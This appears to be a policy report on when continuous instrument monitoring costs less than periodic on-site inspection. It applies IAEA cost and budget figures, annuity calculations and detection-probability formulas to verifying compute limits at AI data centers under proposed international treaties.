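# When Continuous Monitoring Costs Less Than Periodic On-Site Inspection: Cost Models and Their Use for Data Centers

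## Visits, continuous monitoring and how to compare them

Many agreements forbid an activity at a known site. A reactor operator must not remove spent fuel from its pond, a factory must not ship a banned type of missile, and under some proposals for artificial intelligence, a data center must not run a computation above a certain size. The inspectorate, the body that checks compliance, can send people to the site periodically or install instruments that record continuously. Its budget rarely covers as much of either as it would like, so someone has to decide whether to pay for visits or instruments at each site.

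Inspectors see a site as it is on the day of the visit, plus any evidence left from earlier days, and each visit adds to the cost. Instruments miss little while they work, but they have a high upfront cost and can break down or be tampered with. Periodic visits will probably catch a violation that lasts a year, but probably not one that lasts a weekend and leaves no evidence. To catch the shorter violation, an inspectorate must pay for many visits or for one set of instruments.

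### Three regimes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, has used every version of this arrangement, so its equipment is a good example.

In the simplest regime, inspectors visit a site, count, measure, take samples and leave. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the IAEA's work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. That is a little over two per facility, so the average site has no inspector on most days. Such infrequent visits are useful because inspectors can use devices that show whether anything was disturbed between them. The most common is the metal seal, a numbered cap that closes a container so that nobody can get in without leaving evidence. At a later visit, inspectors replace the seal and take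 the old one to headquarters, where staff compare its markings with their records. The IAEA reported in its October 2022 *Bulletin* that its inspectors had verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. A metal seal doesn't record when a container was opened or send an alert, but an opening in March can still be detected in September.

An unattended recorder collects data between visits. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes cameras that take a picture at intervals of one second to ten minutes or more, and a battery-powered neutron detector that travels on a cask of spent fuel and stores its readings for up to eight weeks. Inspectors can review the data at their next visit, using software that detects movement in the pictures. The recording doesn't have to be strictly continuous, but the interval between pictures must be shorter than the act the camera should catch. Gabor Hadfi,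 then head of the IAEA's camera team, gave the example of a store where moving anything takes a crane, so cameras can take pictures less often than at an enrichment plant. A recorder raises the chance of finding a violation but does little to speed up detection, because the inspectorate learns of a violation, or of a recorder breakdown, only at the next visit.

With remote transmission, the same kinds of instrument send their data to the inspectorate, so inspectors need not visit to collect it. Inspectors can remotely query some electronic seals, which send a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre at short intervals and log the time and duration of every opening. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), remote transmission reduces inspection effort and, because the instruments also report on their own condition, allows faster repairs. The state must agree to its use.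 Inspectors still need to make visits, because an anomaly in a camera or seal record does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and the glossary says they resolve such cases by verifying the material itself. But they can travel when a record gives them a reason to. When the IAEA introduced an online enrichment monitor at Natanz in Iran in January 2016, it expected such devices to reduce the number of samples its inspectors take and so save money, but it gave no figure for the saving.

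### What an inspectorate would check at a data center

A data center is a building full of networked computers. This report concerns data centers that contain AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Developers of the most capable models use thousands of these chips at once. The arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its total FLOP is a rough measure of its size. Inference is the use of a finished model. Because chips differ in speed, negotiators also need a common unit for them, usually the H100-equivalent. It expresses any collection of AI chips as the number of H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, with the same computing power. A hundred H100-equivalents may be a hundred H100s or a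 smaller number of faster chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher et al. estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit. Another treaty might set different thresholds, but the checks would be much the same.

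Some of those checks concern hardware. They confirm that the declared chips are still on site and that the building has no hidden room with more of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using cameras to guard against tampering and diversion, and inspecting the building during construction to check for hidden rooms. Buildings change slowly and removing thousands of chips takes time, so occasional visits should work fairly well for these checks, especially if the racks are sealed.

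Checking what the chips compute is harder. A rack of servers running a forbidden training run looks much like one answering customers' questions, and there may be little left to see afterwards. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that for inspections to reveal unauthorised training, the site would probably need chips that log their activity. Because such a chip is an unattended recorder, visits alone may hardly be an option for this part of the task, and the choice may be between logs that inspectors read on site and logs that the chips transmit.

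All this applies only to sites the inspectorate knows about. Wasil and colleagues list ways to find secret data centers, including satellite images, customs records, power consumption and whistleblowers.

### Three ways to compare the regimes

The comparison depends mostly on six quantities. The last column of the table gives each a value for a small worked example. These values are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for a real data center.

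| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Violation duration: how long the forbidden activity lasts | 1 month |
| e | Trace persistence: how long after the violation ends a visit could still find evidence of it | half a month |
| λ | Visit rate: average number of visits a year | the inspectorate's choice |
| p | Per-visit detection probability: the chance that one visit finds a violation when it or its traces are present | 0.8 |
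| c | Cost per visit, with everything included | $50,000 |
| M | Annual monitoring cost: the full yearly cost of the instruments, with their purchase spread over their life | $400,000 |

Suppose that visits are evenly spaced and that the violation starts on a day unrelated to their schedule. Inspectors can detect it during the month it lasts and for half a month afterward, a window of one-eighth of a year. Each visit in a year has a one-in-eight chance of falling in that window and, if it does, an 80% chance of detecting the violation. Each of the first eight visits therefore adds ten percentage points to the probability of detection, bringing it to 80%. From the ninth visit on, the window sometimes contains two visits, and each further visit adds only about two points (if the second visit's chance of success does not depend on the first's). The alternative is a set of instruments with remote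 transmission that detects the same violation with a probability of 95%. The inspectorate can buy the whole set or none of it.

One way to compare the two regimes is to fix the detection probability that the agreement requires and find the cheapest way to reach it. The IAEA plans its work for individual states in roughly this way. Its glossary defines a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material (eight kilograms for plutonium) within a given period, and planners then choose measures and their frequency to meet it. In the example, a 50% requirement takes five visits, which cost $250,000 and are cheaper than instruments. A 90% requirement takes thirteen visits, which cost $650,000, so instruments are cheaper.

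An inspectorate can also start from a fixed budget and ask which regime detects more. The budget can be in inspection time instead of money. Under the standard safeguards agreements, the IAEA may use at most 50 person-days of inspection a year on a reactor, where a person-day is one inspector with access to the facility on one day for up to eight hours. In the example, a budget of $400,000 buys either eight visits, which give 80% detection, or the instruments, which give 95%. A budget of $300,000 is too small for the instruments but buys six visits, which give 60%.

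The remaining method assigns a dollar value to undetected violations and finds the lowest total of monitoring costs and expected losses. Suppose the inspectorate thinks there is a one in ten chance of a violation during the year and values an undetected one at $10 million. Without monitoring, the expected loss is $1 million. Eight visits cost $400,000 and leave a fifth of that loss, for a total of $600,000. Instruments cost the same and leave a twentieth, for a total of $450,000. If an undetected violation is valued at only $3 million, each visit costs $50,000 but prevents an expected loss of $30,000. Instruments also cost more than the loss they prevent, so the cheapest option is not to monitor the site.

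| Criterion | What is fixed | Visits | Instruments | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost for a required detection probability | 50% | $250,000 | $400,000 | Visits |
| | 90% | $650,000 | $400,000 | Instruments |
| Highest detection for a fixed budget | $400,000 | 80% | 95% | Instruments |
| | $300,000 | 60% | not affordable | Visits |
| Lowest total cost, undetected violations included | $10 million per undetected violation | $600,000 | $450,000 | Instruments |
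| | $3 million per undetected violation | $300,000, with no visits | $415,000 | Neither |

Every row uses the same site and prices. The verdicts differ because the instruments cost slightly less per percentage point of detection (about $4,200 against $5,000 for visits) but can only be bought as a block of 95 points, and an inspectorate that needs 50 points has no use for the other 45. A claim that one regime "costs less" therefore means little without a stated criterion and the target that goes with it.

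The choice of criterion for an AI agreement is partly political. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends weighing the costs of monitoring against the risks of dangerous AI activities, but adds that the risks are "likely an overwhelming consideration in most cases". Under the third criterion, this means setting a very high price on an undetected violation, so the regime with the highest detection probability is preferred almost regardless of its cost. This seems right for a run that could end in catastrophe, but much less so for a violation that exceeds the limit by a few percent. A required detection probability implies the same kind of valuation, though governments can agree on the number without agreeing on the reasons for it. Similarly, in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a number of on-site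 inspections to allow per year. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, both numbers were political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The two sides could not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

### What the existing models leave out

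The example treats the chance of a violation as given, but a real operator takes the monitoring into account when deciding whether to cheat. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s as the "inspection game", in which an inspector with limited resources faces an inspectee who would gain from a violation. Much of this work is about how best to allocate inspections. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector distributes a limited number of them over time. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) reviews models that divide a fixed effort among several countries and their facilities, which is the fixed-budget criterion. In *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), the inspector tries to minimise the impact of violations, which is close to the total-cost criterion.

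Inspection models rarely include continuous monitoring among the options. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explicitly states the usual premise that inspection resources are limited and "complete surveillance is not possible". That is reasonable for tax audits, but for a single building with a few doors and a known number of chips, it rules out an option the inspectorate might want to buy.

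Writers on AI agreements consider both visits and continuous monitoring, but mostly qualitatively. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses the costs of monitoring without giving figures. It also raises the question of whether inspectorates could cover only something like the 50 largest data centers in the world or would have to cover far more, which would greatly affect any total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous coverage.

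Andersson Sundén and colleagues go further and recommend continuous monitoring as the main layer of an AI treaty, with on-site inspections as a backstop. They draw on a database of 33 arms control treaties, in which standing international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. The pattern is suggestive, but it shows only what inspectorates chose, and they may differ from pairs of rival states in ways other than cost, such as how many sites they cover and how much they are trusted.

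Few published models compare periodic inspection with continuous monitoring for a treaty, and none seems to use inputs from data centers. Anyone who wants the comparison has to assemble it, taking detection probabilities from inspection theory and the budgets of real inspectorates from arms control and nuclear safeguards. Methane leak regulation adds a case in which operators already choose between periodic surveys and sensors that stay on site.

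## What visits cost and what instruments cost

The worked example put the cost of a visit at $50,000 and the annual cost of instruments at $400,000. Each figure is a total of many smaller costs, and leaving some out on one side skews the comparison. Counting only the inspectors' days on site understates the cost of visits, as counting only the hardware does for instruments. Comparing the full purchase price of the instruments with a single year of visits makes the instruments look more expensive than they are.

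Every dollar amount below is an assumption, chosen so that the parts add up to those two totals. Euro amounts are either published figures or sums and ratios of published figures, which are labeled "calculated".

### The cost of a visit

A person-day of inspection counts only access to a facility, so an inspector who flies for two days and spends one hour on site uses one person-day. This suits the unit's main purpose, which is to limit the burden on a site, but it leaves out most of the cost.

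Suppose two inspectors spend three days at a data center, or six staff-days. Each spends another two days traveling and waiting, and together they spend ten staff-days at headquarters preparing for the visit and writing it up. A staff-day costs $1,000, including benefits and office space.

| Item | Assumption | Paid by | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on site | 6 staff-days | Inspectorate | $6,000 |
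| Travel and idle days | 4 staff-days | Inspectorate | $4,000 |
| Preparation and reporting | 10 staff-days | Inspectorate | $10,000 |
| Fares and lodging | $2,500 per inspector | Inspectorate | $5,000 |
| Portable equipment, shipping, laboratory work | lump sum | Inspectorate | $10,000 |
| Escorts and preparation at the site | 9 staff-days | Site | $9,000 |
| Lost operating time | lump sum | Site | $6,000 |
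| Total | | | $50,000 |

Pay for the six person-days of inspection is $6,000, or 12% of the visit's total cost, so an estimate that counted only this pay would leave out most of the cost.

Lost operating time is the most uncertain cost in the table. It can be zero if inspectors only walk along the racks and check seals, but it can exceed all the other costs if they need the machines to stop.

Travel is easier to cut. The IAEA bases some of its inspectors in Tokyo and Toronto instead of at its Vienna headquarters. In *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation*, Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues (2022) say the two offices have doubled the number of inspection days that inspectors can conduct, made travel cheaper and reduced equipment shipments. If the whole gain came from saved travel and waiting, inspectors sent from Vienna were losing at least half of each trip. The paper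 gives no numbers to support the claim and says there is no evidence that anyone systematically documented such savings. Still, the claim is an informed judgement, since Khlebnikov once ran the IAEA division that supplies safeguards equipment. In the table, an inspector who lived near the site might save $3,500 a visit, or $7,000 for the pair of inspectors. The office itself is a fixed cost, so it saves money only where there are enough sites nearby.

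Travel costs can also rise sharply, as they did during the pandemic. In 2021 IAEA inspectors spent 2,136 extra calendar days in quarantine, more than 14% of their days in the field that year. None of those days counts as a person-day of inspection. Some inspectors drove across Europe to reach a site, and in an extreme case inspectors chartered private flights.

Short notice also costs money. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 cases that year of "complementary access", which lets inspectors into a location within 24 hours and sometimes with two hours' notice. Unless its inspectors are already in the area, an inspectorate has to keep people on standby and buy last-minute tickets to arrive unannounced. A randomized schedule therefore probably has a somewhat higher c than a fixed one with the same number of visits.

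### What the IAEA's budget implies for c

The IAEA's accounts give a rough check on the $35,000 that the table charges to the inspectorate. The next table takes its 2010 and 2019 site counts from Cooley and colleagues, its latest site count from the IAEA's figures for 2024, and its 2026 budget from the IAEA's current budget document, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The 2010 and 2019 counts include facilities and the "material balance areas" that contain smaller locations. A material balance area is a zone within which an operator must account for all nuclear material.

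| Year | Regular budget for safeguards | Sites | Budget per site (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €110.2 million | 1,170 | €94,000 |
| 2019 | €142.9 million | 1,324 | €108,000 |
| 2026 | €171.4 million | over 1,300 (2024 count) | at most €132,000 |

The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for part of the rise. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of sites grew by 13% and the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by about a quarter.

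Dividing the 2026 budget by the roughly 3,000 verification activities in a year gives about €57,000 each. An extra visit would cost less than this, because much of the budget pays for things that an extra visit would not increase. The budget breaks down as follows.

| Use of the 2026 safeguards budget | € million | Share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Three divisions that carry out inspections (calculated sum) | 68.6 | 40% |
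| Instruments: supply and development | 25.0 | 15% |
| Safeguards information technology | 18.2 | 11% |
| Management and shared services (calculated sum) | 18.0 | 11% |
| Information analysis, including satellite images | 14.4 | 8% |
| Laboratory analysis of samples | 12.6 | 7% |
| Planning, methods and training | 9.5 | 6% |
| Special projects and other verification (calculated sum) | 5.1 | 3% |

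The inspection divisions alone cost about €23,000 per activity (calculated). An extra visit should cost the inspectorate between €23,000 and €57,000, near the bottom of that range if it already has analysts and laboratory time to spare, and higher if it has to hire. The assumed $35,000 falls inside the range if a euro is worth roughly a dollar. The size of the assumed visit, six days, is also realistic. Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about five days per activity (calculated).

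Costs vary widely around these averages. Verification in Iran under its standing safeguards agreement accounts for €10.5 million of the inspection divisions' €68.6 million, about 15% for one state (calculated). A site that the inspectorate distrusts, or that has complicated processes, can cost many times the average to inspect. An AI inspectorate would also start without the procedures and trained staff that the IAEA has built up over decades, so its early visits would probably cost more than later ones.

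Staff time makes up most of the cost of an inspection visit, and fares are a small part. Across the whole IAEA, including its work on nuclear power and medicine, salaries and benefits account for 74% of the 2026 operating budget and travel accounts for 4%.

### Spreading the purchase over the service life

Visits cost about the same every year, whereas an inspectorate pays for most of an instrument set before it has recorded anything. To compare the two, planners convert the purchase into an equal yearly payment, the annuity:

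A = K · r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here K is the price with installation, n is the service life in years and r is the yearly interest rate. A payment of A at the end of each year for n years is worth A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)² + … + A/(1 + r)ⁿ = A · (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)/r today. Setting this equal to K and solving for A gives the annuity formula. If the price of visits stays constant in the comparison, r should be the interest rate after inflation.

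Suppose the instruments for a data center cost $700,000 and installation costs $300,000, so K is $1 million. With r at 5% and n at seven years, (1.05)⁻⁷ is 0.7107, and A is $50,000 divided by 0.2893, or about $173,000 a year. This is about $30,000 more than the $143,000 a year from dividing $1 million by seven, because A includes the cost of capital.

The annuity already covers replacement if the next set of instruments costs the same as the first, so a separate line for replacement would count that cost twice.

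The result depends heavily on n, which engineers and accountants may estimate differently. In October 2002 the IAEA and its suppliers met at Brookhaven National Laboratory to agree on standards for unattended equipment. A draft requirement called for accelerated testing equivalent to ten years of use. Several participants thought this might be too long, because manufacturers often supported equipment for only five to seven years. The same meeting had to find a replacement for Windows NT 4.0, which the IAEA's computers ran and Microsoft no longer supported, although the computers themselves may still have worked.

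The annuity for the assumed instruments is about $130,000 with a ten-year life and about $231,000 with a five-year life, and the difference of roughly $100,000 would pay for two visits a year. It is safer to set n by how long the supplier will provide parts and security updates than by how long the device could last, especially for equipment that has to resist a capable adversary. Cabling can outlast several generations of instruments, so its cost can be spread over a longer period. If the $300,000 of installation work lasts 15 years and the instruments last seven, the two annuities total about $150,000.

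The formula also assumes that the inspectorate can pay K when it falls due, which the IAEA has trouble doing. It estimates that it needs €8.4 million in 2026 to replace ageing safeguards equipment. The regular budget for that year sets aside €6.0 million for capital projects across the whole organisation, none of it for this replacement programme. The IAEA hopes that voluntary contributions will fill such gaps. Cooley and colleagues put voluntary spending on safeguards at €20.1 million in 2019, on top of the €142.9 million regular budget, and note that it goes to things like training and expensive equipment rather than to verification itself. An estimate of instrument costs based on the regular budget alone will therefore be too low.

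Equipment for a single demanding site can cost millions. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited is building a plant at Rokkasho to make fuel that contains plutonium, and the IAEA estimates that it will need €6.4 million there for 2026 to 2028, mainly for equipment and software. At the assumed interest rate and over a seven-year life, that is about €1.1 million a year (calculated), excluding anything the IAEA spent before 2026. A plant that handles plutonium in bulk is at the expensive end of the range, and nothing suggests that a data center would need as much.

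### Upkeep, data links and data review

After installation, the instruments still need maintenance, a connection and somebody to review their data. The site also has costs, such as power, space and staff to escort the technicians.

| Item | Paid by | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and installation, as an annuity | Inspectorate | $173,000 |
| Upkeep and spare parts | Inspectorate | $45,000 |
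| Data links and storage | Inspectorate | $12,000 |
| Data review, 60 staff-days | Inspectorate | $60,000 |
| Power, space and escorts for technicians | Site | $30,000 |
| Subtotal | | $320,000 |

Retail prices are a poor guide to the first two lines. The IAEA's surveillance cameras have housings that show tampering, three layers of cryptographic protection, and batteries that last for long periods without outside power. Participants in the Brookhaven meeting worried that equipment could wait in a country for months before the IAEA took control of it, giving an adversary time to alter it. An inspectorate therefore has to pay for custody or for checks on arrival. It may also have to stockpile parts; by the end of the meeting, the IAEA had already bought critical components in case suppliers stopped making them.

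The IAEA's budget again provides a rough check. Around 2016 the agency had about 1,400 cameras and 700 radiation and other sensors in use. Its 2026 budget for instruments, €25.0 million, comes to about €12,000 per device (calculated). Adding €8.7 million of instrument work that has no regular funding and the €8.4 million for replacements raises this to about €20,000 (calculated). Both figures are probably too high, because the IAEA has most likely added devices since 2016 and the budget also pays for seals and handheld detectors. At these rates, the assumed $218,000 for purchase and upkeep would cover 11 to 18 devices. This is a plausible number for one industrial site, since a typical CANDU reactor, a Canadian heavy-water design, has around 20 sensors.

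Data links are cheap at sites with a good connection and expensive elsewhere. At the Brookhaven meeting, a speaker proposed radio links inside reactor buildings because running cables there costs so much. Other participants pointed out that the signals might disturb plant equipment such as cranes. A data center has network cables in every room, but they belong to the operator, so an inspectorate would need its own line or strong encryption.

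The cost of data review rises with the recording rate. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces about 53,000 a year, and one that takes a picture every second produces 31.5 million. The IAEA uses software to detect movement in the pictures, but inspectors must still check whether what it finds matches the operator's declarations. The agency takes still pictures rather than film partly because they are easier to process. Better software could reduce the 60 staff-days, but people must still write it, test it and decide what to do with its output.

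### False alarms

Instruments sometimes raise false alarms, and inspectors must visit the site if nobody can check an alarm remotely. If f false alarms a year lead to a visit, they add f × c to the annual monitoring cost. One such alarm a year raises the assumed M from $320,000 to $370,000.

Keeping f that low takes work. Suppose the site has 20 instruments, and each gives one false alarm a month because of something like a power dip or a cleaner bumping a camera. Analysts must then settle 239 of the year's 240 alarms without a visit. If they settle only 95%, the remaining twelve alarms lead to twelve visits, which cost $600,000, nearly twice as much as the rest of the ledger.

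A second kind of instrument adds to K but may pay for itself by lowering f. The IAEA, for example, analyses radiation readings together with pictures from its cameras, so an inspector can see remotely what caused a change in the reading. Raising the alarm threshold also lowers f, but the instruments then miss some real violations.

Inspectors who travel to a site because of a false alarm can carry out routine checks there, which may replace a scheduled visit. So if the inspectorate also has a schedule of visits to keep, f × c is an upper estimate of what false alarms cost. But a visit may cost more than c if the alarm calls for an urgent trip.

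### Outages that the instrument reports

When an instrument reports its own failure, a technician must travel to repair it, and the inspectorate may have to send inspectors in the meantime to cover the period without a record. If there are g reported outages a year, each requiring a repair trip that costs R and k compensating visits that cost c each, they add g × (R + k × c) to M. One outage every two years, with a $10,000 repair trip and one $50,000 compensating visit, adds $30,000 a year and brings M to the $400,000 of the worked example. Failures that nobody notices add nothing to M, but they lower the chance of detection.

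The number of compensating visits the inspectorate needs depends on how long the outage lasts and how quickly evidence disappears. If traces last two weeks, a single visit at the end of a month-long outage cannot find a short violation from the first two weeks. A careful inspectorate would also send a team halfway through, or pay more to have the instrument repaired within days.

Storage and batteries prevent some failures from creating a gap, so spending on them reduces g. The draft standards at Brookhaven called for storage for 100 days of data and batteries that last at least three hours. If only the data link fails, the instrument keeps recording and the inspectorate gets the data late. If the mains power fails for an hour, the batteries keep the instrument running. Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* still lists reliable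 power and communications among the main difficulties.

In nuclear safeguards, a gap in the monitoring record can cost much more than a visit, because inspectors rely on the record to avoid measuring nuclear material again. Measuring a container is slow and complicated, so they do it once and then seal the container or place it under a camera. At the next visit they check the seal and the pictures, and if nobody has opened or moved the container, the old measurement still holds. Sandia, an American national laboratory that develops seals and surveillance systems, says they save substantial cost and time for this reason.

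After a gap in the monitoring record, inspectors can no longer infer today's contents from last year's measurement, and they may have to measure the material again. The cost depends less on the gap's length than on how much material someone could have moved during it. An hour without camera images may cost nothing at a store where moving material requires a crane, but it may put the whole inventory in doubt at a plant where workers can carry material away in minutes. To guard against gaps, the IAEA typically uses its fibre-optic COBRA seals together with metal ones, so that the record stays unbroken if one fails.

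Only part of this applies to data centers. After a gap in the camera record, inspectors can re-establish what hardware is present by counting the chips again. They probably can't reconstruct what was computed during the gap, because computation may leave little trace. If they can't, that information is lost permanently, and paying to prevent outages makes more sense than paying to recover from them.

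### Who pays

The IAEA's budget shows what verification costs the agency but not what it costs reactor operators, who prepare for visits, escort inspectors and sometimes change their schedules. Cooley and colleagues describe an operator that organised work at three facilities so that a single inspection team could cover them all. The IAEA avoided the cost of extra teams, and the operator bore any cost of rearranging the work.

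Member states pay almost all of the IAEA's share of safeguards costs. The agency expects to recover about €1.5 million under safeguards agreements in 2026, less than 1% of the safeguards budget (calculated). Member states' payments sometimes arrive late. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU said that €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's assessed contributions, was still outstanding. An inspectorate that is short of cash has a reason to choose options that shift costs to someone else, even if the total cost rises.

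In the worked example, this can change which option costs less. Suppose the agreement requires an 82% chance of detection, which takes nine visits a year. The site pays $15,000 toward each visit. With instruments, it pays $30,000 directly, plus its share of the visits caused by false alarms and outages, which average one and a half a year.

| | Nine visits | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate pays | $315,000 | $347,500 |
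| Site pays | $135,000 | $52,500 |
| Total | $450,000 | $400,000 |

Instruments cost $50,000 less in total, but an inspectorate that looks only at its own budget will choose visits and save $32,500. The site then pays $82,500 more than it would have with instruments. The difference in total cost grows when visits cost the site more in lost operation. If each visit costs the site $60,000 in lost operation instead of $6,000, nine visits cost $936,000 in total and instruments cost $481,000, but the inspectorate's own costs stay the same.

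The inspectorate can also make the opposite error. If the agreement makes the operator buy and maintain the instruments, the inspectorate pays for little more than data review and will want instruments even where two visits a year would do. The simplest way to avoid both errors is to choose the regime by total cost and settle separately who pays, for example by having the inspectorate compensate sites or charge them a fee. The IAEA's standard agreements set a weaker limit. As Cooley and colleagues quote them, safeguards must avoid "undue interference" in a state's nuclear activities and fit prudent management of the facilities. This protects operators from the worst disruption but does not require anyone to add up their costs.

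Some of the burden on the site is hard to put in dollars. Cameras and logs that run all year can reveal more about a company's work than a few escorted visits, and Smartt lists states' hesitancy about remote transmission among the obstacles to its growth. An operator with valuable secrets might prefer nine disruptive visits even if instruments would cost it $82,500 less a year. A negotiator can count that preference as a cost of continuous monitoring, or spend money on instruments that record less.

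## Detection probability and detection delay

The worked example gave six visits a year a 60% chance of detecting a violation, assuming that the visits were evenly spaced and that the violation's start date was unrelated to their schedule. But an operator planning a violation has an incentive to find out the dates. If the violation starts just after a visit, inspectors making the same six visits will miss it. The value of a visit therefore depends on the schedule and on what the operator knows about it.

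### The chance that visits catch a violation

Visits at random times are the easiest to analyze. Suppose inspectors make λ visits a year on average, and a visit is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was. They can find the violation while it lasts and for as long as traces remain, a window of length d + e. In a short stretch of time h, such as an hour, the chance that a visit takes place and finds the violation is about λph. The chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − λph, and the chance that it doesn't happen in any of the (d + e)/h hours of the window is (1 − λph) raised to the power (d + e)/h. As h gets smaller, this approaches exp(−λp(d + e)), so the probability of detection is

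P = 1 − exp(−λp(d + e))

With twelve visits a year, p = 0.9, and a seven-day violation that leaves no traces, λp(d + e) = 12 × 0.9 × 7/365 = 0.207, so P is 19%.

If inspectors come at a fixed interval T and the operator doesn't know the dates, a window shorter than T contains a visit with probability (d + e)/T. The detection probability is then P = p(d + e)/T, or p·d/T if there are no traces. Monthly visits catch the seven-day violation 21% of the time. This is slightly better than random visits, which sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. The difference grows with the length of the violation. Monthly visits on fixed dates catch a 30-day violation 89% of the time, against 59% for twelve random visits.

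If the operator knows the inspection dates, P is zero whenever d + e is less than T, because the operator can start a violation right after one visit and no evidence will remain by the next.

A longer window contains several visits. Let n be the number of whole intervals in the window and f the fraction of an interval left over. The table gives the general formulas and applies them to the worked example, where d + e is one-eighth of a year and p is 0.8.

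| Schedule | Detection probability | 6 visits a year | 13 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates the operator doesn't know | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − pf) | 60% | 90% |
| Random dates | 1 − exp(−λp(d + e)) | 45% | 73% |
| Fixed dates the operator knows | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 0% | 80% |

With six visits, an operator that knows the dates in advance can avoid them, so only random dates offer protection. Thirteen visits on a published schedule cover every possible window, so that schedule does better than random dates.

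This advantage disappears if the activity leaves no traces and the operator can stop it for a day. Inspections on known dates then give no protection at any frequency, because the operator can pause the activity for each visit. Random visits are harder to evade only if the notice is shorter than the time the operator needs to stop and clean up. With 24 hours' notice, an operator that can do this in an hour can evade random visits as easily as scheduled ones.

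All three formulas also assume that each visit succeeds or fails independently. If inspectors miss a hidden room in March because it isn't on their floor plan, they will probably miss it in April too, so extra visits help less than the formulas predict.

### How many visits a 90% chance requires

Solving the random-visit formula for λ gives the number of visits needed for a required detection probability:

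λ = −ln(1 − P) / (p(d + e))

For P = 90%, −ln(1 − P) is 2.30. The next table uses p = 0.9. Its second column assumes that the violation leaves no traces, and its third column assumes that traces last 100 days.

| Violation duration | Random visits a year, no traces | Random visits a year, traces last 100 days | Known fixed dates, no traces, operator can't pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 133 | 9 | 53 |
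| 30 days | 31 | 7 | 13 |
| 90 days | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 year | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of random visits are rounded to the nearest whole visit, so ten visits give slightly less than 90% in the 90-day row and three give slightly more than 90% in the last row.

If a violation leaves no traces, the number of visits needed to catch it is inversely proportional to its duration. To catch a seven-day violation, inspectors would have to come every two or three days, which would cost $6.65 million a year at the assumed $50,000 a visit. The cost of instruments hardly depends on the duration, so there is a break-even duration below which monitoring costs less than inspection.

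The same inverse relation holds for p. If visits are half as likely to succeed, the inspectorate needs twice as many.

Traces matter most for short violations. If evidence lasts 100 days after a seven-day violation ends, inspectors have 107 days to detect it and need nine visits instead of 133. For a year-long violation, the same traces reduce the number of visits by only one.

The last column has lower numbers than the second because a single visit that succeeds 90% of the time meets a 90% requirement, so every possible window needs only one visit. A 95% requirement would take two visits in every window and roughly double the numbers in the last column.

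If visits in the worked example have to be random, meeting a 90% requirement takes 23 visits instead of 13 and costs $1.15 million instead of $650,000. Meeting a 50% requirement takes seven visits instead of five and costs $350,000, which is still less than the $400,000 for instruments. A budget of $400,000 buys eight visits, which give a 55% chance of detection if they are random and 80% if they are evenly spaced and the operator doesn't know the dates.

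### How long detection takes

Detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery. The formulas below assume the violation continues until someone finds it. Delay is mostly irrelevant for short violations, because inspectors either catch them while they are happening or never do.

Suppose inspectors visit at intervals of T and always detect an ongoing violation. A violation that starts on a random day then runs for T/2 on average before it is detected, and one that starts just after a visit runs for T. If each visit detects the violation only with probability p, inspectors miss it (1 − p)/p times on average before detecting it, and each miss adds T to the delay.

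| Schedule | Average delay, random start | Average delay, start just after a visit | Twelve visits a year, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates, perfect visits | T/2 | T | 15 and 30 days (with p = 1) |
| Fixed dates, imperfect visits | T/p − T/2 | T/p | 19 and 34 days |
| Random dates | 1/(λp) | 1/(λp) | 34 days in both cases |

With random visits, the average delay is the same whenever the operator starts, because the date of the last visit gives no information about the next. However, this average equals the worst-case average for fixed dates, and individual delays can be much longer. With twelve random visits a year and p = 0.9, there is a 7% chance that a violation runs for more than three months. On a fixed monthly schedule, the chance is 0.1%, because three visits in a row would have to fail.

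Fixed inspection dates are at least as good as random ones if the only aim is to keep long violations from continuing. Random dates are useful against short violations, which an operator could fit between visits if the dates were known.

### What inspection games show about schedules

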